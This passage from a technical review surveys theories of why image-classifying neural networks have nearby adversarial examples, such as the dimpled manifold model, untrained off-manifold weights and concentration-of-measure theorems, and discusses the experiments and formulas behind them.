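Other evidence appears to contradict the steep slopes. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) argues that networks form boundaries only along features that distinguish the classes, and are insensitive in every other direction. In its test on artificial data, the boundary was much closer along the one informative direction than along any other. But those data also varied randomly in the uninformative directions, and training on such variation makes a network insensitive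 to it. Training has no such effect in directions where the data never vary, so both results may be right.

### Does training bring the boundary closer to real images?

Shamir and colleagues could not plot the decision boundary in 3,072 dimensions, so they measured its average distance from CIFAR-10 test images while training a ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image network. The distance fell quickly during the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. They interpreted the fall as clinging and the fluctuation as dimpling.

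They also concede that the distance was already small before training. With so many dimensions, a random boundary is likely to pass close to any given image. In the plane and the cube, one can watch the boundary move to the data, but on CIFAR-10 it starts so close that it is hard to tell whether training drew it to the images.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the same quantity on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They estimated each distance with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. DeepFool may miss a shorter route, so its distances are upper limits on the true ones.

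They too found the boundary very close to the images before training. After one epoch it was much farther away. It then moved back toward the images for the rest of training, quickly at first and more slowly later. The boundary was equally close to training and test images.

These results support part of the dimpled model. The images were farther from the boundary after one epoch than at the end, so their final closeness comes from training, not from the random start. Mickisch and colleagues also found that misclassified images lie closest to the boundary and that the boundary keeps moving towards them. They suggest the loss causes this by penalising mistakes, much like the hammer blows. The results give less support to the two phases. The boundary first moved away from the images, then kept approaching them while the network was still learning the labels, with no clear point at which clinging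 ended and dimpling began.

Tanay and Griffin's conjecture about overfitting has even less support, because the boundary approached the images while test error was falling, and overfitting would have made test error rise.

None of these curves shows the shape of the boundary, because an image can be close to a boundary that runs alongside the manifold, one that cuts through it nearby, or the edge of a small misclassified region. The direction of adversarial perturbations is a better guide to the shape. Shamir and colleagues, using real images, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, using their circles, report perturbations that point mostly off the manifold. However, most random directions in a high-dimensional space also point mostly off the manifold.

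### Explaining nearness and noise

The dimpled model's answer to the first puzzle, why adversarial examples are so near, is the steep slope. Let s be the network's score for the correct class minus its score for the wrong one. If s changes roughly linearly near an image x, then the distance to the boundary is about

$$\frac{s(x)}{\|\nabla s(x)\|_2}$$

For example, a lead of 10 and a slope of 33 give a distance of 0.3, about the average length of the perturbations that Shamir and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. They think steep slopes make training easier by allowing shallow dimples, but also bring adversarial examples close to the original images. They expect any method that limits the slopes to make training harder and the network less accurate, which is consistent with robust networks being less accurate on unaltered images.

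The model also explains how every cat image can have an image that the network labels guacamole close to it, even when no photograph of guacamole is nearby. Huge regions off the manifold contain images that no camera would produce, and the network has to label these too. A sheet in a room has only one perpendicular direction, which would be too few for ten classes or a thousand. Real images have thousands of off-manifold directions, so each pair of classes can have its own.

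This view concerns perturbations that leave the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues object that it can't be the full explanation, because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold in 2019. Shamir and colleagues note that Stutz and colleagues regarded those examples as ordinary generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on realistic images that the network hadn't been trained on. If so, the on-manifold examples need a separate explanation, but they are also much farther from the original images than the off-manifold ones.

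Shamir and colleagues use a short calculation to explain the second puzzle, why the perturbation looks like static. They rotate the coordinates so that a step of length 1 towards the nearest picture of guacamole is (1, 0, 0, …, 0). A random step of length 1 at right angles to it has the form $(0, x_2, x_3, \ldots, x_n)$. The squares of the n − 1 entries after the zero add up to 1, so a typical entry is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of length 0.3 would change each value by about 0.0054, or 1.4 of the 255 brightness steps, up in some places and down in others.

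The calculation assumes a random direction. Being orthogonal to the manifold rules out k directions and leaves n − k, which include many regular patterns. A faint checkerboard that alternates between $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $-1/\sqrt{n}$ has entries of exactly the right size but does not look like noise. The explanation therefore also requires the network's off-manifold gradient to have no visible structure, which neither clinging nor dimpling implies. Shamir and colleagues' own images are evidence against this premise, since the perturbations they found under an L2 limit tend to follow the outline of the object.

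### Deeper dimples, and the problem of transfer

Shamir and colleagues hold that adversarial training leaves the boundary alongside the manifold and only deepens its dimples. Suppose an attack moves each image a distance of ε to the boundary and another ε past it. Training on the moved images with their correct labels then requires dimples about 2ε deeper. Deeper dimples take more training, which would explain why adversarial training is hard. They also force sharper bends in the boundary, which may miss small clusters and so reduce accuracy. Shamir and colleagues illustrate the deepening with two three-dimensional toy networks that started from the same weights. The one trained on perturbed points had visibly deeper dimples.

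Deeper dimples also change the direction of the gradient. They increase the distance to the boundary in directions off the manifold but leave the distance along it about the same, so the on-manifold part makes up a larger share of the gradient. This is how the model accounts for perturbations of robust networks partly resembling the new class.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) draws on Tanay and Griffin's picture to offer a different conjecture, that adversarial training keeps the boundary from tilting toward the manifold. If the boundary were perpendicular to the manifold, the gradient would lie along the manifold and the perturbation would produce a plausible image.

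If the dimples are deeper, a somewhat longer step straight off the manifold should still fool a robust network, whereas if the boundary is upright, such a step should never reach the boundary. The sine curve experiment slightly favours dimples, because general adversarial training did not produce an upright boundary there. Mickisch and colleagues' measurements fit both accounts. When they replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples, the boundary stayed farther from the images, at nearly twice the usual L2 distance on MNIST.

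Shamir and colleagues suggest that training on random noise should also deepen the dimples, since random perturbations lie mostly off the manifold. But such training barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST networks against FGSM. This result could still be consistent with the dimple model if the network is steep in only a few off-manifold directions. A random perturbation with 784 entries typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any one direction, so training on it would push the boundary back very little.

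Transfer is the main problem Shamir and colleagues leave open. A perturbation that fools one network often fools others with different architectures, starting weights and training images. They hope the shape of the manifold, which all these networks share, will help explain this.

If there were only one off-manifold direction, this view would explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Every network's boundary would lie just above or below the manifold, so the same step could cross many of them. But if k is 128 for CIFAR-10, there are 2,944 off-manifold directions, and the manifold does not single out any of them. Two networks that were steep in independent random off-manifold directions would typically have gradients about 89 degrees apart, and a perturbation made for one would have to be about 54 times as long to fool the other. Perturbations transfer much better than that, so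 the networks must share particular directions that are not selected by chance. The dimpled model, however, explains why perturbations look like noise by treating the direction as random.

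## How training can leave a network sensitive in directions the data never vary

The dimpled manifold model requires a network's score to change steeply in directions perpendicular to the data manifold, but it doesn't explain why it would. One possible cause is the network's random initial weights. Training changes weights only in response to data, so if the data never vary in some direction, the weights for that direction can keep their initial values. Those weights still affect the score of any input shifted in that direction.

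### A linear classifier with untouched weights

He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, begin with a linear model, which gives each input the score $w \cdot x$. Suppose that only the first k coordinates of the training data vary and the other n − k are always zero. For an example x with label y (1 or −1) and a loss L that depends on the score, one training step of size η is

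$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, y \, L'(y\, w \cdot x)\, x$$

Every update is a multiple of a training example, so it is zero in the last n − k coordinates. The weights in those coordinates keep their initial values however long training runs.

For example, let n = 3,072 and k = 20, and draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.018. The 3,052 untouched weights then form a vector of length about 1. If an image has a score of 1, a step of length 1 against that vector brings the score to zero, and a longer step flips the label. The step changes each pixel value by about 0.018, or 5 of the 255 brightness levels. It is white noise because its entries come from the random starting weights. If the starting weights had been ten times smaller, the step would need to be ten times longer.

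This boundary also leans. If the image is a distance of 5 from the boundary, measured along the manifold, the trained weights have a length of 1/5 and the boundary leans by about 79 degrees. Tanay and Griffin needed overfitting to produce such a lean, but here the random starting weights are enough. With the smaller starting weights, the lean is only 27 degrees.

### The theorem for two-layer networks

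Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument to a network with m hidden units:

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. The training data lie exactly in a k-dimensional linear subspace. The entries of each $w_i$ start as independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/n, and gradient descent then trains them on the logistic loss. Each output weight $u_i$ is set randomly to $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ and stays fixed. The theorem holds for any number and arrangement of training points within the subspace.

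The gradient for each $w_i$ is again a multiple of x, so the off-manifold part of $w_i$, written $\hat{w}_i$, keeps its starting value. If a of the m units are active at x (have a positive input), then with high probability the off-manifold gradient of the score has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{a\,(n-k)}{2mn}}$$

With half the units active and the same n and k, this is 0.5. The matching upper bound is 1, and the typical value is about 0.7.

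A steep gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because units can switch on or off as the input moves and change the slope. Melamed and colleagues get around this by choosing a different direction from the gradient. For an input with a positive score, they use

$$z = \alpha\left(\sum_{u_i<0} \hat{w}_i - \sum_{u_i>0} \hat{w}_i\right)$$

where α sets the length. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the effect of z on each unit comes mainly from that unit's own $\hat{w}_i$. The step therefore raises the input of every unit with a negative output weight and doesn't raise the input of any unit with a positive one. Negative units that were already active pull the score down, and any that switch on pull it down further. If $a_-$ negative units are active at x, the label flips at a length of at most

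$$\|z\|_2 \le 8\sqrt{2}\; N(x)\; \frac{m}{a_-}\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-k}}$$

z points in the same direction for every input with a positive score, and the opposite direction works for inputs with a negative score. So a single pattern of static, with its size and sign adjusted, can fool the network on every input.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. It requires $n-k \ge 32(m-1)\ln(m^2 n)$, which limits the number of hidden units, $m$, to at most 8 when $n$ is 3,072 and about 200 at ImageNet size. If a quarter of the units are active and negative, the bound on the perturbation's length is about 45 times the score, while the distance between an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image is 55.

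The theorem is more informative about how the bound grows with n. The loss gradient shrinks exponentially as scores rise, so training effectively stops once the lowest score reaches about $\log^2 n$. The bound for images with the lowest score therefore grows much more slowly than the length of an image, which grows as $\sqrt{n}$. At realistic sizes, the score's gradient is a better guide to the distance. Dividing a score of 1 by a slope of 0.7 gives a distance of about 1.4.

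### Smaller starting weights and regularization

If the weights that training leaves unchanged cause this sensitivity, starting them smaller should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues prove that reducing the standard deviation of the initial weights from $1/\sqrt{n}$ to $1/(n\sqrt{2})$ limits the off-manifold gradient to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Changing the label would then take a perturbation with about the same norm as the image.

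L2 regularization adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \|w_i\|_2^2$ to the loss, so weights that would otherwise stay fixed are multiplied by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, they shrink to a tenth of their original size in about 46,000 steps.

They tested both remedies on 7 points along a line in the plane and 25 points on a flat sheet in three dimensions, this time training every layer. Ordinary training left the boundary close to the data. Starting from weights a third as large, or adding regularization, moved the boundary much farther from the data in the off-manifold direction. With the default starting weights, either remedy left the boundary almost perpendicular to the sheet. A five-layer network trained on the line behaved the same way.

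In a larger test, Melamed and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. They ran PGD from 200 points without restriction, only within the subspace, or only perpendicular to it. Starting the first layer with smaller weights made the unrestricted and perpendicular perturbations longer but hardly affected those within the subspace. This is good evidence that weight components that training leaves unchanged produce adversarial examples when the data actually lie in a linear subspace.

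### Static that comes from the data

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that this vulnerability vanishes if training continues to convergence. Under the logistic loss, the trained weights keep growing while the untouched ones stay the same, so the untouched ones matter less. In the linear example, raising the image's score from 1 to 10 would increase its off-manifold distance from 1 to 10. But this growth is slow, because the loss gradient at a score of 10 is about 1/6,000 of what it is at a score of 1.

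They propose a source that survives convergence. In their model the data form q clusters, each close to its own flat k-dimensional piece. Each piece also has a random offset, with variance τ² in each of the n coordinates. Within a cluster, images hardly vary off the manifold, but the offset identifies the cluster and therefore helps predict the label. A two-layer ReLU network trained to convergence picks it up, and a perturbation along a signed sum of the offsets flips the label. If c is the share of clusters that have the rarer label, the perturbation's size is at most of the order of

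$$\|z\|_2 \sim \frac{k}{c\,\tau\sqrt{q\,(n-k)}}, \qquad \|z\|_\infty \sim \frac{k\sqrt{\log (n-k)}}{c\,\tau\,(n-k)}$$

The assumptions limit τ² to a maximum of about k/n. At that maximum, the L2 bound levels off as n grows, while the L-infinity bound falls towards zero. Much of this difference arises because a perturbation of fixed L2 length changes each pixel less when it is spread over more pixels.

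In simulations of such data, smaller starting weights and regularization improved robustness only slightly, which makes sense if the direction comes from the data.

Of the two sources, only the offsets can explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Starting noise differs from one network to the next, but the offsets are in the data, so every network trained on those data can learn them. A perturbation along the offsets would still look like static to a person. To compare the two sources directly, one could train one group of networks from the same starting weights on different data and another group from different starting weights on the same data, then measure transfer within each group.

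Haldar and colleagues also padded real images, the MNIST digits, with a grey border, which adds directions in which the data never vary. A border three pixels wide raises the number of pixels, n, from 784 to 1,156 and leaves every distance between digits unchanged. Convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters at every position) became easier to fool as the border widened. The L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool them fell and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

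Padding had a similar effect on L-infinity attacks on Fashion-MNIST, and so did raising the resolution of ImageNet pictures of dogs and churches. Going from 64 to 320 pixels a side raised n from 12,288 to 307,200, while the two-nearest-neighbour estimate of k rose only from 29 to 31. The L2 result is the most convincing, because an L-infinity limit allows longer perturbations when there are more pixels.

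### Curved manifolds

These theorems assume that the data are flat, at least within each cluster. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show that a classifier has just as much freedom off the manifold when the data are curved. They were studying explanation maps, which use gradients to show which inputs mattered to a decision.

In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient now lies almost entirely in the income and taxes directions. The term also creates adversarial examples, because an error of 0.001 in the tax figure shifts the score by 1.

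Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, restate the general theorem of Anders and colleagues. For a smooth manifold of lower dimension than the space around it, there is a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold and has any off-manifold gradient we choose, provided the chosen gradient is itself the gradient of some function. Adding this function to a classifier changes its off-manifold slopes without changing its outputs on the manifold. On the unit circle, for instance, adding $\frac{c}{2}(\|x\|_2^2 - 1)$ leaves every score unchanged but adds a slope of c in the outward direction.

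So fitting the data perfectly doesn't determine how close adversarial examples are or whether they look like random noise. Anders and colleagues prove that a classifier's gradient can match any suitably scaled target picture, even a drawing of a dog, with a mean squared error of at most k/n, or 0.7 percent in the example with n = 3,072 and k = 20.

The theorem shows only that such classifiers exist. Mackey and colleagues point out that regularization and limited capacity also shape how a trained network behaves off the manifold, so that behaviour isn't arbitrary.

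The argument about untouched weights doesn't carry over to curved data. Points on a circle vary in both directions of the plane, so a linear classifier trained on them has no untouched weights. The curve $(\sin t, \sin 2t, \ldots, \sin 100t)$ is one-dimensional, but training on it can change all 100 weights. The number of untouched weights depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, which can be far larger than k. Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when training on a curved manifold produces small perpendicular perturbations.

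### Directions in which the data vary a little

Sensor noise alone makes photographs vary slightly in every direction, so training will eventually change all the weights, though it may take a very long time. He et al. show that if the data have variance σ² in the off-manifold directions, the time a linear network needs to learn the weights in those directions grows as 1/σ².

Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions contain 95 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10, and the other 2,856 contain 5 percent. The average variance in the second group is about 1/250 of that in the first, so weights along those directions would take about 250 times as long to learn. In MNIST, He and colleagues found that the variance in the most variable direction is about $5 \times 10^{16}$ times that in the least variable one. When they changed a trained network's weights along the least variable direction,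 its output for a handwritten 2 stayed the same until they also moved the image in that direction.

Even fully learned weights can be harmful. With N training examples, chance correlations between the labels and the tiny off-manifold variations push the best-fitting weights to about $1/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$. These weights become small only when N is much larger than 1/σ². Tanay and Griffin found this overfitting, so slow learning and overfitting both cause problems in the same low-variance directions.

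In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they learn some features slowly. In their example, wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so a perfect classifier must also use whether the animal has a beak. Gradient descent must take steps small enough for the high-variance feature, wing length, so it is slow to learn the low-variance one, the beak. They prove that in logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, the loss quickly falls to a level set by the overlap between classes in the high-variance features and then slowly approaches its minimum, so training can look finished long before the decision boundary is in the right place.

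They tested this by training on unaltered images for much longer than usual. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, but robust accuracy kept rising as training continued to 1,000. It rose faster with a second-order method, which takes longer steps in directions where the loss curves less. That method reached about 80 percent robust accuracy on MNIST against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs of first-order training gave about 60 percent against changes of up to 8/255, compared with the 46 percent that Mądry and colleagues got from adversarial training.

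Those figures may overstate the networks' robustness. After such long training, a network is so confident that the loss gradient PGD follows almost vanishes, and the attack can fail even when adversarial examples are close. Haldar and colleagues report only PGD attacks. An attack that used the network's scores instead of its loss would be a better test. Robustness also didn't improve in networks with batch normalization, a very common step that rescales the signals between layers.

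Their account explains why adversarial training works. Perturbed images vary in every direction, including those in which the originals barely vary, so training on them quickly changes weights that ordinary training barely affects. The account also helps explain why removing the low-variance directions before training does not make networks robust in practice, a finding they cite against the simpler theory. Removal gets rid of useless directions, but it can also discard useful features such as beaks.

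### Depth and shared weights

Two-layer networks with standard starting weights have slopes too small to match those of real networks. If the score is 1, a perturbation of length 0.3, which is usual for CIFAR-10, can bring it to zero only if the slope is 3.3. That is nearly five times the slope supplied by the weights that training leaves unchanged, and a more confident network would need a steeper one.

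Later layers could compensate for the first layer's untrained weights. He et al. show that in a deep ReLU network, the first layer's weights for directions in which the data never vary keep their starting values, but the signal then passes through layers that do train. For deep linear networks, under some conditions on the starting weights, they find that training changes the length of the combined off-manifold weights but not their random direction. If the network starts out responding too weakly to the data, training strengthens its response to both on-manifold and off-manifold changes, and if it starts out responding too strongly, training weakens both.

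Convolutional networks are harder to explain. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and is applied to patches from every part of every image. Those patches vary in all 27 directions, so no filter weight stays at its starting value. Yet the padding experiments used convolutional networks, and an unvarying border still made them easier to fool. Presumably the filters learned from pen strokes also respond to faint patterns in the border.

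A trained network is also more sensitive in some off-manifold directions than in others. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes how to calculate a set of adversarial directions for each image from the network's weights. Removing those directions from the perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01 to 9.20 percent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42 percent. Weights left unchanged from initialisation would also make the network more sensitive in particular directions, so this result doesn't rule them out as the cause. But the method has to recalculate its directions for every image, whereas the perturbation in Melamed and colleagues' theorem follows the same line for all of them.

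## The view that high dimension alone puts errors close by

The explanations based on leaning boundaries, dimples and untouched weights all assume that images lie near a low-dimensional surface. Some researchers think this assumption is unnecessary, because the dimension n is so large that errors would lie close to almost every image even if images filled the whole of pixel space.

### Thousands of tiny changes that add up

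Goodfellow and colleagues made the first argument of this kind, for a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε raises the score most by moving every value in the direction its weight favours, $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. No term in the sum then cancels another, and the score changes by

$$w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, n\, \bar{w}$$

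where $\bar{w}$ is the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size does much less. If a coin flip decides whether each value rises or falls by ε, the average change in the score is zero. The variances of the n terms add up, so a typical change is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon^2 w_i^2} = \varepsilon \sqrt{n}\; w_{\mathrm{rms}}$$

where $w_{\mathrm{rms}}$ is the root mean square of the weights. When the weights are all the same size, the attack moves the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as far as the noise does. With n = 3,072, weights of ±0.01 and ε = 8/255, the attack shifts the score by 0.96 and the noise typically shifts it by 0.017. Because noise cancels itself out in this way, training on it did little for Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST networks.

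Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close to linear because designers choose components, such as ReLU units, that behave linearly and are therefore easy to train. Their evidence is the success of FGSM, which takes a single step as if the network were linear. With ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87 percent of rescaled CIFAR-10 images and assign the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 percent.

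Tanay and Griffin object that the ordinary score $w \cdot x$ also grows in proportion to the number of pixels $n$, so a larger image needs the same change per pixel as a smaller one. They enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which multiplied $n$ by 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size. The perturbations that made the classifier get 99 percent of the digits wrong had an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

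They also point out that a linear classifier can be free of adversarial examples. Before they added pure-noise images to their set of pictures with a black or white right half, the shortest path from a picture to the boundary turned that half grey, and a person would also call the result halfway between the classes.

Both sides are right about different classifiers. If the score has no constant term, the distance from x to the boundary is

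$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\, |\cos\varphi|$$

where φ is the angle between the image and the weights. The boundary is close, relative to the length of the image, only when the two are nearly perpendicular. Random weights in n dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any image, with a cosine of around $1/\sqrt{n}$. The weights Tanay and Griffin found line up with the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, and enlarging the digits doesn't change that. So a large n makes it possible for the boundary to be close, but the weights decide whether it is.

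*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity. A ReLU network is linear within each of a huge number of small regions, and the paper computed exactly where a straight line from an image passes from one region to the next. An image and its FGSM example lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more regions than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does refute the strict version, but the network's output can still be almost linear along the line if its slope changes little from one region to the next.

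### Boundaries that bend a little

How straight does a boundary have to be? Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, answered this with a mixture of attack and noise. They pick m directions at random and let the attacker use only combinations of those. When m is n, this is an ordinary attack, and when m is 1, it is random noise. If the boundary is flat and the shortest perturbation has length r, the shortest one within the m directions has a length of about

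$$r_m \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\; r$$

because a random m-dimensional subspace contains a share of about $\sqrt{m/n}$ of the length of any fixed vector.

The rule still holds if the boundary is somewhat curved. Let R be the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary anywhere, on either side, without crossing it. A boundary that curves with radius R departs from a flat one by about $t^2/2R$ at a sideways distance t. Random noise has to travel about $\sqrt{n}\,r$ to reach the boundary, and at that distance the departure is about $nr^2/2R$. This is small compared with r only if R is much larger than $nr/2$. For m random directions, the theorem requires R to be at least about $5rn/m$, which is 500 times the adversarial distance when m is one percent of n.

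They tested the rule on four networks, two small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. For subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the n dimensions, the perturbations were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. An attacker confined to a random subspace with one percent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. This is good evidence that the boundaries are nearly flat at that scale, but not that they are nearly flat at the scale of pure noise, where the distances on ImageNet are nearly 400 times r.

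### One noisy copy in a hundred

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned the flat boundary into a prediction about individual images. Add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label, and that part has standard deviation σ however large n is. If the boundary is at distance d, the share of noisy copies that get a wrong label is

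$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If one copy in a hundred is wrong, the boundary is 2.33σ away. The noise itself has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, because it also spreads in the n − 1 directions that don't matter. For σ = 0.1:

| Images | n | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary | Ratio |
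|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 2.8 | 0.23 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 | 24 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 | 167 |

Errors can be very rare under random noise and still lie very close to the input. On ImageNet, the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is, although 99 percent of the copies are classified correctly. If the noise caused only one error in a million, the boundary would be 4.75σ away, still about 82 times closer than a typical copy.

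To see whether real networks behave like this, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which the network misclassified one percent of the noisy copies of each test image, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the results for most images were close to the line the formula predicts. In one ImageNet example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 made the network label a panda a miniature poodle one time in a thousand. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was furthest from the line, and its boundaries were farther away than its errors in noise implied.

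This answers much of the first puzzle, but it leaves open why networks make these errors in noise when people cope with noise better. Training on noisy images doesn't easily remove the errors. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained this way reached 99.9 percent accuracy on noisy training images, but only 77.5 percent on test images with the same noise.

### Networks that pass a noise test

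Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, studied the same contrast from the side of someone testing a network. Suppose the nearest error is at distance r behind a flat boundary, and the tester draws random perturbations from a ball of radius cr. A draw crosses the boundary only if at least 1/c of the ball's radius points that way, and the probability of this is at most

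$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{c^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

On CIFAR-10, a random perturbation ten times as long as the adversarial one (c = 10) has a one in ten million chance of causing an error. This probability falls exponentially with the input dimension n, so finding a nearby error by random trials soon becomes impractical.

They trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart, attacked each image, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image where the attack worked. The first row below gives the share of images on which the attack fooled the network. The other rows give the share of those images on which at least one random perturbation also did.

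| Test images | CIFAR-10 pairs | Fashion-MNIST pairs | ImageNet (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by the attack | 89.96% | 53.01% | 94.2% |
| Fooled by noise up to 2 times as long | 0.17% | 0.09% | – |
| Fooled by noise up to 5 times as long | 2.57% | 13.35% | – |
| Fooled by noise up to 10 times as long | 40.57% | 57.43% | 2.5% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the CIFAR-10 error count is far higher than a flat boundary would allow. With a flat boundary, 2,000 draws of noise ten times as long as the perturbation the attack found should produce errors on at most 0.02 percent of the images, but they produced errors on 41 percent. Either the attack often missed a closer error, which would make the noise more than ten times as long as the true shortest perturbation, or the boundary curves towards some images.

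Sutton and colleagues also note that the contrast disappears if the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to zero as n grows, because random noise then keeps causing errors at a steady rate. A noise test misses a network's errors only if the network has a small margin around its images. Accurate networks tend to have such a margin, so unstable ones can look stable in the test.

### Theorems that hold for every classifier

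Several theorems from 2018 make assumptions about the data instead of assuming that the network has a flat boundary. They use concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the probability outside any set containing half of it lies close to that set.

For example, suppose each of an image's n pixel values is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the images are split by whether their average brightness is above one half. When n is large, the average hardly varies, so most images lie close to the boundary. Their typical L2 distance from it is $\sqrt{1/12}$, or about 0.29, for every n, while the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one is $\sqrt{n}$. Other ways of dividing the space in half don't put the images much farther from the boundary.

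Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a general version. It assumes that

- pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and each class c has a probability density that never exceeds some number $U_c$ (a class spread evenly over the whole space has $U_c = 1$);
- the classifier gives every point in the space a label, and gives label c to no more than half of the space.

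Then a random image of class c is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

$$1 - U_c\, \frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The proof starts with the points that the classifier does not label c, which fill at least half of the space. By concentration of measure, the points farther than ε from all of them have a volume of at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$. The published theorem mistakenly has 2π in the exponent, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects using the theorem's proof. The probability that an image from the class falls in this region is at most $U_c$ times the volume bound. With $U_c = 1$ and ε = 1, the theorem guarantees nearby errors for 99.3 percent of images, however good the classifier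 is.

The guarantee is much weaker in the L-infinity norm, where the closeness of adversarial examples is most puzzling. For example, a classifier that only checks whether one pixel is brighter than 0.5 assigns half of the space to each class, yet fooling it takes an average change of 0.25 to that pixel.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) starts from a classifier that already makes some errors. If the data are concentrated and the classifier gets one percent of them wrong, half of the data lie within a fairly small distance of an error, and adding a second small distance covers nearly all of them. Ford and colleagues give the exact figures for normally distributed noise. If one noisy copy in a hundred is wrong, half of the copies are within 2.33σ of an error, and by the same inequality 99 percent are within 4.65σ. No boundary with the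 same error rate keeps errors farther from the typical noisy copy than a flat one does.

This guarantee covers the noisy copies, not the original image, and a network's performance on the two can differ. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small perturbations of clean digits better than an ordinary network, but Ford and colleagues found that it does no better on noisy ones.

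### What the theorems need from the data

Photographs don't fill pixel space evenly, and the theorem is very sensitive to this. If the pixel values of a class used only half of the available range, $U_c$ for CIFAR-10 would be $2^{3072}$. The theorem would then guarantee nothing below an L2 distance of 26, while the usual attacks are shorter than 2.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated real classes are. They enlarged each class to at least 30,000 images by flipping, cropping and filtering, then computed the volume $V$ of the smallest box that contains them and has sides along the class's principal directions. In a dataset of vegetable seed photographs, $-\ln V / n$ averaged 0.80 for 32×32-pixel images and 2.91 for 96×96-pixel images. Even at the lower figure, the theorem applies only to perturbations larger than about 0.5 per pixel, half the range from black to white.

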